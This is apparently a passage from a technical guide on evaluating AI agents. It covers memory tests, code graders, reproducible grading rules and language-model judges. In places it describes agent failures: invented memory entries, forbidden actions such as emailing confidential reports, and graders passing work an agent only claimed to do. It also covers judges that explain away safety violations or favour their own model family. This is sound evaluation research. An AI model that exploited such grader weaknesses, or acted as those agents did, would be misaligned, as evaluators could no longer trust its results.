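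Only the final answers are graded, because memory systems store information too differently for one check of the notes to suit them all. Numbers and yes-or-no answers must match exactly, and a judge model grades the rest. Each conversation also comes with an optional hint describing how a person would organise the notes. For the delivery task, a hint might be to keep one current delivery place per user and replace it whenever the user changes it.

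The table gives accuracy with and without these hints. Mem-agent keeps its notes in text files.

| Agent | Relationships | Changing states | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over past messages | 18.3% | 21.4% | 40.0% |
| Mem-agent, no hint | 50.6% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Mem-agent, with hint | 79.4% | 78.6% | 60.0% |
| Mem0, no hint | 48.1% | 61.9% | 6.7% |
| Mem0, with hint | 74.1% | 81.0% | 64.3% |

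Hints helped in all six comparisons, and in the payment tasks they moved Mem0 from far below simple search to well above it. The payment tasks used Gemini 3 Pro and the others used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the payment column can't be compared with the others. If an agent succeeds only with a hint, it can maintain a good structure but didn't choose one by itself. If it fails even with the hint, the problem is in keeping or using the notes. For example, Shutova and colleagues found that models sometimes invented entries during runs of hundreds of updates. Their main score is the one without hints, so it isn't comparable with the result a developer gets after adding such a hint to the agent's instructions.

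### Baselines and trick questions

An empty-memory baseline puts the same questions to an agent with nothing in its store. In the delivery task, such an agent should say it doesn't know. If it answers "the locker", either the question reveals the answer or the agent guessed well. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark on remembering how users like to interact, agents without memory sometimes matched or outscored agents with a notes file. A likely reason is that some users want what the model does by default, so passing those items is poor evidence of memory.

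*HEAMS* (2026) deals with lucky answers differently, by showing the judge model what the store contains. On questions about stored content, the judge must not reward an answer that matches the expected one but contradicts the store.

Tests of learning across tasks need one more baseline, repeat runs without memory, because an agent may fail a task it once solved even if its memory did no harm. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) reran an agent without memory on tasks it had solved in most of three earlier trials, also without memory. It failed 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it used their memory system, WikiTrace. Without the repeat runs, the failures with WikiTrace might have looked like damage done by the memory. Memory can do real damage, though. A judge model examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had always solved without memory, and traced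 52% to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often because the item was wrong.

A full-context baseline puts the whole history in the prompt, so the agent doesn't need a memory store. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 92% of a sample of questions correctly this way, while ChatGPT, using the same model and its own memory feature, answered 58%. ChatGPT usually recorded the facts but often lost them later when it compressed its notes. ChatGPT has since changed, but the comparison still shows how to distinguish a storage problem from a reading problem.

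Long prompts can themselves cause errors. On the standard version of LongMemEval, GPT-4o scored 87.0% when it received only the relevant conversations and 60.6% when it received the full history. The history must also fit in the model's window. GPT-4o-mini's window holds 128,000 tokens, so it lost the oldest part of the 355,000-token dialogues before it received the questions. It scored 30.7%, compared with 50.3% for the same model with a good search tool. This comparison is weak evidence of how well the model reads a complete history.

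Some memory tasks change a fact to test whether an agent keeps its notes up to date. LongMemEval's judge accepts a response that also mentions the old fact, as long as the answer it gives is the new one, so "You first chose your neighbour, but it's now the locker" would pass. In MemoryAgentBench, the agent reads a true fact followed later by a false replacement, and is instructed to trust the newer one. An agent that answers from general knowledge gives the old fact and fails. GPT-5-mini got 78% of these questions right when they needed one fact and 28% when they needed several. No other agent exceeded 7% on the questions that needed several. The task is feasible when the list of facts is short. o4-mini scored 80% with a list of 6,000 tokens, but only 14% with 32,000.

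Suites also need questions about information the user never gave. LongMemEval has 30 of these, each with a false premise, and the correct response is to say that the information is missing. Like BFCL's no-call tasks, they are useful only alongside ordinary ones, since an agent that always says it doesn't know would pass all 30. The agent's instructions must also match the grading rule. The prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tells the agent to say when its memories are insufficient, "but still try your best". An agent that follows this prompt will admit its doubt and then guess, which a strict grader might mark as a failure.

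### Resets and task order

All these comparisons assume that each trial starts with the right store. Suppose a faulty agent writes down a delivery place only if its notes don't already contain one. A suite has two tasks, and the right answer to both is the locker. In the "changed" task, the user picks the neighbour and later switches to the locker, as before. In the "fixed" task, a user picks the locker and never changes it.

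| Notes file | Answer to "changed" task | Answer to "fixed" task | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped before each task | Neighbour (wrong) | Locker (right) | 1 of 2 |
| Never wiped, "changed" task first | Neighbour (wrong) | Neighbour (wrong) | 0 of 2 |
| Never wiped, "fixed" task first | Locker (right) | Locker (right) | 2 of 2 |

The score can be 0%, 50% or 100%, even though the agent, the tasks and the grader are the same in every row. In the last row, a leftover note hides the fault that the "changed" task is meant to expose. A leftover note would also invalidate a question with no answer, because the agent would confidently name a place that its current user never mentioned.

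The simplest remedy is to give every trial a new memory store and check that it is empty before the first conversation. This is harder with a commercial product that doesn't offer such control. When Wu's team tested ChatGPT, they had to clear its memory by hand through the website after each question.

MemoryAgentBench asks many questions about each text, so that the agent doesn't have to reread hundreds of thousands of tokens for every question. In the adapted LongMemEval, the average is 60 questions per dialogue. If the agent can write notes while it answers, the contents of its memory store may change between the first question and the last. The evaluation harness can prevent this by saving a copy of the store after the reading stage and restoring it before each question.

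A test of learning across tasks can't start with an empty memory, because it measures the lessons stored there. Lee and colleagues built their memory from a separate set of training tasks and made it read-only during the test, so the order of the test tasks could not affect it. If an agent is supposed to keep learning during the test, task order can affect its score, so evaluators have to publish the order they used, or run several orders and report how much the score varies.

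## How is a grading rule written so that it gives the same verdict on every machine?

A grader written in code gives the same verdict on every machine if it reads only the saved evidence from the trial and the files that come with the task. Verdicts usually differ between machines because the code also depends on something else, such as the computer's clock, its language settings or the installed version of a library. A consistent rule can still be wrong, so whoever writes it also has to decide which results count as correct. If the refund grader is written to require $100 when the correct refund is $40, it will reject the correct refund on every machine.

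Anthropic recommends code graders wherever possible because they are fast, cheap and easy to debug. Their main weakness is that they reject valid results in a form the grader's author didn't expect.

### Comparing answers

An exact-match grader compares the answer with a stored text. It usually normalises both first, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces. "The  Locker" then matches "the locker". Too much normalisation makes different answers look the same. A rule that deletes all punctuation turns 1.5 into 15 and −40 into 40.

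Some graders only check that the expected text appears somewhere in the reply. This accepts more phrasings but also some wrong answers, since a search for "40" succeeds on "$140" and "order 1040". It can also fail correct answers if the expected text is itself wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task where a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent changed the database correctly and gave the right total, $708, but failed because its reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

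A rule that grades numerical answers needs a tolerance. Anthropic found that the grader for CORE-Bench rejected "96.12" because it expected 96.124991…. A tolerance of 0.005, the most that rounding to two decimal places can change a number, would accept the shorter answer. It would be too loose for small quantities, though, accepting 0.001 in place of 0.004. A relative tolerance, such as 1% of the right answer, scales with the answer but allows no error when the right answer is zero.

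The grading rule also has to treat a score exactly at the threshold the same way the task instructions do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found tasks in its own suite where agents were instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Agents that followed the instruction and stopped at the target failed.

### Matching a tool call

Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces a task from the Berkeley leaderboard about a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls, and the expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A plain text comparison would reject the same call with its arguments in another order. Patil and colleagues instead turn each call into a syntax tree, a structured record of its parts, so the grader can compare the function's name and the name, type and value of each argument.

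*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) first checks whether the output parses, then whether it has the right functions and argument names, and finally whether the content is identical. Reporting these results separately shows how close a failed call came. But if the output doesn't parse, CallNavi repairs it with another prompt, so the later checks may give credit for a call that would have failed in use.

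Even a syntax-tree grader can be too strict. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, identify five ways in which BFCL's checker rejects correct calls:

- It compares lists in order, even when the order has no meaning.
- It requires every argument in the expected call, even one that the agent can leave out because the tool has a default value.
- It treats differences in capitals, spacing, punctuation and timestamp format as errors.
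- It cannot compare objects nested inside other objects.
- It can misread a list of lists, which may be a single nested value or a set of acceptable alternatives.

These rules suit BFCL's own tasks much better than tasks from other collections. On Glaive, another set of tool-calling tasks, the original checker passed 44% of GPT-5.3-chat's outputs, while Agarwal and colleagues' revised version passed 88%. The revised checker uses a small language model to compare differently worded phrases and accepts those with a similarity of at least 0.85. This tolerates harmless rewording, but the verdict now depends on the version of that model, and an output with a similarity very close to 0.85 could pass on one machine and fail on another with different hardware.

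A grader can also run the call and compare the results. In the die example, the call with n=20, k=15 and p=0.4 counts the rolls that are not sixes. A grader that runs this call would accept it because it gives the same probability, about 0.13%, but a syntax-tree grader would reject it. The comparison still needs a small tolerance because computers may round the two calculations differently. Running calls also requires a working copy of every tool. Agarwal and colleagues ruled this out for most of their tasks because these involve thousands of tools, many of them private.

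### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the result. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent's repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that already succeeded.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that takes a delivery date and decides whether the shop still allows a refund. One test uses a delivery on 1 March and expects the answer "yes". If the function correctly reads today's date from the computer, the test will pass until 31 March and fail from 1 April, although nobody has changed the code, so the evaluation harness has to set the date itself.

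Tests can also miss errors. If this suite only tries deliveries from 10 and 45 days ago, a function with a 20-day limit will pass. Adding cases at 30 and 31 days, on either side of the boundary, would catch the error. A test can also be too strict and demand something the instruction never mentions, like the file location in Terminal-Bench.

### Comparing the final database

To compare databases in τ-bench and τ²-bench, an evaluation harness can produce the expected database by carrying out the correct actions on a fresh copy. It then computes a hash, a short code that depends on all of a database's contents, for both the expected database and the agent's database, and checks whether the hashes match.

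Because the hash covers everything, it catches changes the task's author never thought of, such as an accidental edit to another customer's order. It also picks up differences that don't matter. If the refund tool has a free-text field for the reason, "customer request" and "customer changed their mind" produce different hashes.

In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the grader compares the state at the end of each turn, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v3*. Vaghasiya and colleagues inspected 50 of these tasks and found that 20 of the 25 failures were state mismatches. Some were real mistakes, such as a missing action. Others came from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request, or from a grader that stopped the trial before the agent could correct itself.

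State comparison has a problem with tasks where the database should not change. In another τ²-bench task, the user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, replaces the hash with a list of conditions on the final state. If each gᵢ(s) is 1 when condition i holds in state s and 0 when it doesn't, completion is the product

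C(s) = g₁(s) × g₂(s) × … × gₘ(s)

which is 1 only if every condition holds. A judge model can assess matters such as tone afterwards, but it cannot overrule a failed condition. Tool-Veritas also lets an agent correct a failed tool call before the turn ends, and records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair.

Checking only a list of conditions allows irrelevant differences, but it also misses any harmful change that nobody listed. For the refund task, the safest rule sets conditions for the new refund, compares the rest of the database with the original, and names the few fields that may differ.

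### Required and forbidden tool calls

Some graders check which tools the agent called. *PluginEval* (2026) passes a request only if the agent called every required tool with all the right arguments. It also has requests where a particular tool is forbidden, and others where any tool call is a failure.

The author must set the limits on arguments to suit each task. Anthropic's illustrative grader for a support agent requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. A grader with the same $100 limit would pass the mistaken refund of the whole order in our refund task.

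Checking the calls is a form of path grading, which judges the steps an agent took, while outcome grading judges only the final state and the answer. If the refund grader requires a customer lookup before the order lookup, it rejects an agent that starts from the order number and issues the same correct refund. A stricter required path makes the score depend more on how closely the agent follows the author's solution.

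Some steps matter in themselves. In τ-bench, for example, the agent must get the customer's consent before processing a return, but the final database doesn't record that consent. The grader should therefore check that consent came before the return and leave the agent free to choose its other steps. It can check for forbidden actions in the same way. A rule against emailing customer data to outside addresses restricts the agent without prescribing how it does the task.

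### Combining the checks

A task with several checks needs a rule for combining their results into one score. The strictest rule is that every check must pass. A weighted sum gives partial credit, which helps distinguish an agent that almost finished from one that failed early. But it lets good work in one area make up for a serious fault in another. A gate prevents this by setting the score to zero whenever a particular check fails.

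Claw-Eval combines a weighted sum with a gate:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Ye and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2. Completion is a weighted average of the task's rubric items. Robustness measures recovery from errors that the evaluation harness deliberately introduces. If four types of tool return such errors and the agent later gets a successful response from three of them, robustness is 0.75. Safety is 0 if the agent took a forbidden action and 1 otherwise.

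In one published example, an agent advises a professor about a statistical analysis. It scores 0.55 for its clarifying questions (weight 0.15), 0.88 for gathering information (weight 0.20), 0.72 for numerical accuracy (weight 0.35) and 0.88 for content (weight 0.30), so its completion score is about 0.77. No tool errors occurred, so its robustness score is 1 and its total is 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.82.

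A forbidden action would have reduced that 0.82 to zero. Suppose the formula instead added safety to the sum, with weights of 0.6 for completion, 0.2 for robustness and 0.2 for safety. An agent that did everything else perfectly but emailed a confidential report to the wrong person would score 0.8, above Claw-Eval's pass mark of 0.75.

Claw-Eval has 125 forbidden-action rules across 86 tasks, and code applies all of them. In one task, an agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people called Zhang. If the agent messages any of them without asking first, its score is set to zero. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three trials.

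The gate treats minor and severe violations alike. Ye and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent which takes a forbidden, irreversible action is not "partially deployable". They also record the type of each violation, so anyone who prefers graded penalties can apply them to the stored trials. Errors in a gate's rules do more damage than errors in a rubric, because a wrong match makes the agent fail the whole trial, while a faulty rubric item affects only its own share of the score. Gates are therefore best kept for actions that code can identify with little doubt.

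In Ye and colleagues' main runs, the robustness term gave 0.2 points to every trial without a forbidden action, even if the agent completed nothing. They introduced no errors in those runs, and robustness is 1 when no errors occur.

### Evidence from outside the agent's reach

A grader that relies on the agent's own account can pass work the agent never did. Claw-Eval collects three kinds of evidence that the agent can't edit. The evaluation harness records the transcript outside the agent's container. Each simulated service, such as the email system, logs every request it receives. After the agent stops, the harness saves a copy of the files the agent produced and the results of any checks run on them.

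These records can disagree, and the differences can reveal mistakes. Suppose the refund tool processes a $40 refund but its reply gets lost, and the agent tries again. The transcript shows an error followed by a success, which looks like good recovery, so an evaluator with only the transcript would probably pass the trial. But the service's log shows two accepted requests, and the final database shows $80 in refunds.

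Claw-Eval also resets the services' logs between trials, since a leftover refund request could fail an agent that made no mistake.

### What a complete rule specifies

The table lists the details that a grading rule has to fix, with an example of each.

| Detail | Example of a fixed rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The last line gives the refund amount | The grader reads the price of the toaster instead |
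| Units | Money in whole cents | 40 dollars and 40 cents both become "40" |
| Rounding | Halves round up | Python's standard function rounds 2.5 to 2, JavaScript's to 3 |
| Text encoding | UTF-8, in the Unicode form NFC | Two versions of "é" look identical but don't match |
| Time zone | UTC | A delivery at 23:30 in London in winter falls on the next day in Paris |
| Clock | The task file sets today's date | The refund period runs out before someone repeats the test |
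| Random seed | The task includes any randomly generated test inputs | Two machines test the same program on different inputs |
| Dependency versions | A container image identified by its hash | A library update changes how a number looks as text |
| Network state | No network access during grading | A web page changes or disappears |
| Order of checks | Every check runs, in the listed order, on its own copy of the final state | One test deletes a file that the next one needs |
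| Timeouts and crashes | Separate rules for the agent, the environment and the grader | A broken service counts as the agent's mistake |
| Combining rule | All checks must pass | Two teams get different scores from the same results |

Fixing the seed may not be enough, because a new version of a library can produce different numbers from the same seed. Storing the generated inputs avoids this. The instructions in Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* specify Python 3.10, but specifying a language version doesn't fix the versions of other libraries or the operating system's files. A container image fixes all of these.

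Grading rules need to handle crashes carefully. PluginEval counts a failure of its judge model as a failed request, although it records the cause separately, so an unreliable judge lowers the agent's score. Repeating every failed trial is also a mistake, because it raises the score. With one retry, an agent that passes 60% of the time would pass 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84% of the time. Only faults in the environment should lead to a new trial, and the rule's author has to define those faults in advance. If the grader crashes, the evaluator can repair it and regrade the saved trial.

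Time limits in seconds favour fast machines. A limit on the number of tool calls means the same thing on every machine, though a suite still needs a generous time limit to stop an agent that hangs.

### Local tools and portable formats

A fixed rule gives stable verdicts only if the tools return the same data each time. IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* describes a benchmark that ensures this by running its more than 8,000 tools locally. The tools are backed by databases in 62 subject areas, and the benchmark also includes fixed document collections. Tasks may need three to seven dependent steps, and some combine database queries with document search.

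VAKRA's grader repeats the agent's whole sequence of calls against the same tools and checks each intermediate step. IBM designed it to accept several valid sequences, which is possible because it checks what each call returns instead of comparing the calls with a single approved path. The data must stay fixed for this to work, because a live stock-price service, for example, could return a different price when the grader repeats a correct call. But local tools don't test how an agent handles services that change or go offline, unless the designers build such problems into the tasks.

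Verdicts can also differ because agent frameworks record their work in different formats, so a grader written for one may not work with another. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common format for the exchange between an agent and its evaluator. An agent has to support three commands, which start an evaluation, advance the agent by one turn and reset it. After each turn, the agent returns its visible answer, its tool calls and a summary of evidence about how it reached its decisions. A separate file lists the checks, which can match text, inspect tool calls or consult a judge model. If any check fails, the whole scenario fails.

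The format would let a team apply the same checks to agents built with LangChain, CrewAI and other frameworks. It doesn't specify whether "$40" and "$40.00" match, so the checklist above still applies. The current version records each tool's name and arguments but not what the tool returned, and it has no field for the final state of a database. An adapter on the agent's side supplies the evidence, so a faulty adapter could leave out a call. For the refund task, an evaluator would still need the service's log and a snapshot of the database.

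Wattamwar and colleagues call ECP an early proposal and have not yet tested whether the same agent gets the same verdict in different frameworks. They plan to run one set of checks on equivalent agents built in several frameworks.

### Rules for the three example tasks

For all three tasks, the grader runs in a fixed container image without network access and reads text as UTF-8 in NFC form. The task file sets the clock to noon UTC on 14 March 2026. The grader uses no random numbers, runs every check in order and saves each result. A trial passes only if all its checks pass.

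An agent that makes more than 30 tool calls fails. If a service or the container crashes for a reason unrelated to the agent's actions, the trial is invalid and the harness repeats it, up to twice. The report states how many trials this affected. If the grader crashes, the trial has no verdict until someone repairs the grader and reruns it.

The refund task instructs the agent to end its message with a line consisting of "Refund amount:" and a sum in dollars. The grader reads the final database, the refund service's log and the message.

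1. The database contains exactly one new refund, for the kettle in order 1047. The amount is 4,000 cents, and the money goes to the card that paid for the order.
2. Everything else in the database is the same as at the start. The new refund's identification number, time and free-text reason may take any value.
3. The service's log shows exactly one accepted refund request. This catches a second refund that the agent later reversed.
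4. The last non-empty line of the message has the required wording. The grader removes the dollar sign, accepts either no decimal places or two, and converts the sum to cents. The result must be 4,000.

In the scheduling task, the agent is instructed to end with a JSON object that gives each person's starting hour as a whole number. JSON is a standard text format for named values.

1. The object parses and contains the names Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ema exactly once each. The rule mentions repeated names because some programs silently keep the last value while others report an error.
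2. The values are 9, 10, 11 and 12, each used once, in any order.
3. Ben's hour is earlier than Dev's, Ema's is one more than Chloe's, and Dev's is not 12.

The grader checks whether the reply meets the conditions instead of comparing it with a stored timetable. Both methods give the same verdict here because only one timetable is valid, but checking the conditions would also work for a variant with several solutions.

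In the memory task, the instruction tells the agent to end its last reply with a line beginning "Deliver to:". It doesn't list the possible places, because a list would make guessing easier.

1. The notes file was empty before the first conversation, and the harness didn't alter it between conversations. If either condition fails, the trial is invalid, because the agent is not at fault.
2. The grader takes the text after "Deliver to:", changes it to lower case, reduces repeated spaces to one and removes a final full stop. The result must be "locker", "station locker" or "locker at the station", with or without "the" in front.

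The grader reads only the last line, so an agent may mention the neighbour earlier in its reply. The list of accepted phrases will probably miss some correct ones, such as "the parcel locker by the trains", so the grader saves every unmatched answer for a person to review. If the reviewer adds a phrase, the rule gets a new version number and the evaluator regrades all the stored trials.

### Two correct messages on two machines

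Suppose a careless version of the fourth refund check converts the amount in the database to text and requires the sum in the message to match it exactly. One team keeps the shop's data in SQLite, and another has moved it to PostgreSQL, also a common database program. With the usual settings for a price column, SQLite returns the amount as 40 and PostgreSQL returns it as 40.00.

Two agents issue the correct refund, but one writes "$40" and the other "$40.00".

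| Last line of the message | Careless rule, SQLite | Careless rule, PostgreSQL | Full rule, either machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund amount: $40 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Refund amount: $40.00 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The careless rule passes a different agent on each machine, so the totals match even though both agents' verdicts change. To find such faults, an evaluator can grade the same saved trials on two machines with different settings and compare the verdicts trial by trial.

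## What happens when the grader is itself a language model?

Code can check that $40 went back to the right card, but not whether the agent explained the refund clearly. Research reports, advice given in conversation and visual work are also hard to check with code, because they have too many acceptable results to list in advance. Evaluators usually have a judge model grade such work. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, a judge model grades 90 of the 100 tasks, because most end in free-form work such as a note, a reply or an edited file.

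A judge still needs something to compare the work with. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent reconstructs a floor plan from a video. The judge checks the finished drawing against a list of nine objects and ten directions between them. In the published example, the drawing had eight of the objects but only four of the directions.

### Setting up a judge

Suppose the shop wants to grade the refund message for clarity. The evaluation harness could send the judge the customer's request, the refund policy and the agent's message, with two questions. Does the message explain that the refund covers only the kettle? Does it avoid promising anything the policy doesn't allow? The judge answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown" and quotes the words it relied on. Code then passes the message only if both answers are "yes". Code also still handles the database checks.

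Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "unknown" because a judge without enough information may otherwise make something up. The grading rule then has to specify how to handle these answers, for example by sending them to a person. It also has to cover replies that the grading program can't read. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Their program treated an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. Because they hadn't saved the raw replies, they couldn't tell how many verdicts this rule had produced.

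Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each aspect of the work. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) tested six such judges, each looking for one kind of fault, on agent transcripts in which people had marked 281 errors. Together the six found 95% of the errors, while a single general judge found about 54%. But six judges have more chances to raise false alarms. Only 52% of the faults reported by the judge for departures from the plan matched a marked error, although some of the others were real errors that people had overlooked.

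### Comparing a judge with people

Evaluators measure a judge's accuracy by having people grade a sample of the same items without seeing the judge's verdicts. ShellBench did this for 290 items, and the annotators reached a clear answer on 278.

| | Annotators passed | Annotators failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 186 | 12 |
| Judge failed | 16 | 64 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on 250 of the 278 items, or 89.9%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both passed most items. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

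κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the annotators gave their verdicts independently, each at their own pass rate. The judge passed 198 items and the annotators 202, so pₑ = (198 × 202 + 80 × 76) / 278² = 0.596. Kappa is therefore (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A judge that passed everything would agree with the annotators on 73% of these items, but its kappa would be 0.

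Kappa also depends on the mix of passes and fails. On ShellBench's safety criteria, the judge agreed with the annotators on 91 of 101 items, almost the same rate as before. But the annotators passed 88 of the 101 items, so kappa was only about 0.61. The judge passed 3 of the 13 items that the annotators failed.

Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, chose a judge for their industrial maintenance benchmark by comparing models' grades with those of four experts on 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 matched the experts only 69% of the time (kappa 0.44), so the team chose Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed with the experts much more closely. The experts' agreement with one another gave kappas of 0.62 to 0.79, which is a realistic target for a judge. However, Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the agents tested, and a check on 40 tasks is weak evidence that it doesn't favour its own work.

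A language model judge that agrees with human experts on one kind of question may not agree with them on another. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had agents write follow-ups to scientific papers and compared a judge's verdicts with those of the original papers' authors. The judge and the authors agreed on all 41 points about whether a follow-up had met its stated goal, but on only about 69% of the points that the rubric covered about scientific quality and impact.

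### Safety rules and service logs

In Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues compared their judges with people on 300 randomly chosen rubric items, and the scores matched on 95% of them. They also tried using a judge in place of the code that detects forbidden actions and failures to recover from tool errors, but it did much worse.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full transcript and the grader's complete source code for more than 2,000 trials by five models, but not the services' own logs or the files saved at the end. Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with the full logs added.

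| Evidence given to the judge | Safety violations missed (of 27) | Robustness faults missed (of 118) | False alarms (in 50 clean trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and grader's source code | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus the services' logs | 12 | 16 | 2 |

The judge missed the same 12 safety violations both times, so lack of evidence was not the reason. It had the rule and the relevant records but didn't reliably apply the rule to them, and it sometimes explained away what the agent had done. Code that compares every action with a list of forbidden ones can't explain away a violation. To check whether the code was wrong instead, two people reviewed the 27 cases that the judge had missed in the first test, without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the code on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 robustness cases.

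The judge missed 44% of the safety violations, but there were only 27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 63%. It missed 13% of the robustness faults, with an interval of about 8% to 20%. The intervals don't overlap, so the judge almost certainly did worse on safety. But one more missed fault and two more false alarms are too few to show that the logs made the judge worse. When Ye and colleagues extended the first test to all 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations (38.5%), with an interval of 29% to 49%.

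These intervals treat the cases as independent, although the first 12 misses came from only six families of tasks. The test also used only one judge model, and a stronger one might miss fewer violations. But a judge that misses about two in five violations is a poor substitute for code when code can check the rule. The 95% agreement with people doesn't contradict this, because it was measured on open-ended items, which code can't grade.

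### Removing the screenshots

More evidence helps when it contains something the rest of the record lacks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 trials in which agents had operated websites or desktop programs and the benchmark had recorded a failure. The benchmark was wrong in 15.3% of these trials. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, reviewed every trial to decide whether the agent had really failed.

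| | With screenshots | Without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| False fails found by GPT-5.5 | 14 | 8 |
| False fails found by Claude Sonnet | 10 | 6 |
| Agreement between the judges (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. Some of these changes may be chance, since a judge can change its verdict when it grades the same evidence again. But both judges found far fewer false fails, which suggests that the screenshots often contained the proof that an agent had succeeded. The service logs in Claw-Eval record requests that also appear in the transcript as tool calls, which may be why adding the logs made so little difference.

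### Different verdicts on the same trial

A judge is inconsistent if it gives different verdicts on the same trial, and biased if its errors lean in one direction, such as favouring longer answers. Its behaviour can also change when the provider updates the model. Grading a trial twice on the same day can reveal inconsistency, but not a bias that produces the same wrong verdict both times.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* measured consistency by running the same judges five times on up to 59 agent transcripts. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works with more than two gradings and with numerical scores. Alpha was 0.93 for the efficiency of the agent's work but 0.63 for the quality of its plan. A more detailed rubric raised alpha for plan quality to 0.81.

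Narrow yes-or-no items leave a judge less to interpret, but small inconsistencies add up when a trial has to pass every item. Lee, Kim and colleagues had two judges each grade the same 52 papers four times. The table shows how often all four gradings agreed.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single items on the paper's goals | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Single items on honesty | 87.6% | 92.7% |
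| Overall grade of the paper | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single items but much less consistent on whole papers. One changed answer can change a paper's overall grade. If a paper has 20 independent items and each has a 95% chance of getting the same answer all four times, the chance that none of them changes is 36%. GPT-6 Astra's changed answers were probably more often on papers that had already failed for other reasons, where they didn't affect the grade.

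Yes-or-no items also suit some criteria better than others. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges matched people best on a scale from 0 to 5, so a scale may work better for matters of degree, such as clarity. But partial credit brings its own errors. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), psychologists and a judge scored items in agent transcripts from 0 to 2 and agreed on 91.8% of them. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave full marks and the psychologists gave half.

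Another remedy is to set the judge's temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable next word instead of sampling among several. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of disagreement between repeated verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Verdicts can still change at temperature 0 because of small numerical differences between runs.

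The choice of judge model can affect the consistency of verdicts more than the temperature does. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which kept each judge's version fixed, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24% of its verdicts, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

### Position, length and family

Judges that compare two answers can show position bias, meaning that the order of the answers affects the verdict. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% by the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Newer models also show this bias. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict after a swap in only 72% to 76% of comparisons on significance and clarity. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict at least 89% of the time on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness.

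Some of these changes come from ordinary inconsistency, and repeating the comparison in the original order would show how many. Evaluators can reduce the effect of position by running both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie. Grading each trial separately avoids the effect.

Yang and colleagues tested for length bias by padding answers with harmless text that added no information. They measured a bias of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Better judges were less biased in both tests, but still showed some bias.

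A judge may also favour models from its own family. This was a concern in Claw-Eval's 38 dialogues because Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, judged the results and ranked first as an agent. Ye and colleagues reran all the dialogues with three agents, first using Gemini 3.1 Pro as both user and judge, then GPT-5.4. The table shows how many dialogues each agent passed in all three trials.

| Agent | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT-5.4 as user and judge |
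|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 (68.4%) | 24 (63.2%) | 19 (50.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 (65.8%) | 22 (57.9%) | 13 (34.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 (60.5%) | 21 (55.3%) | 18 (47.4%) |

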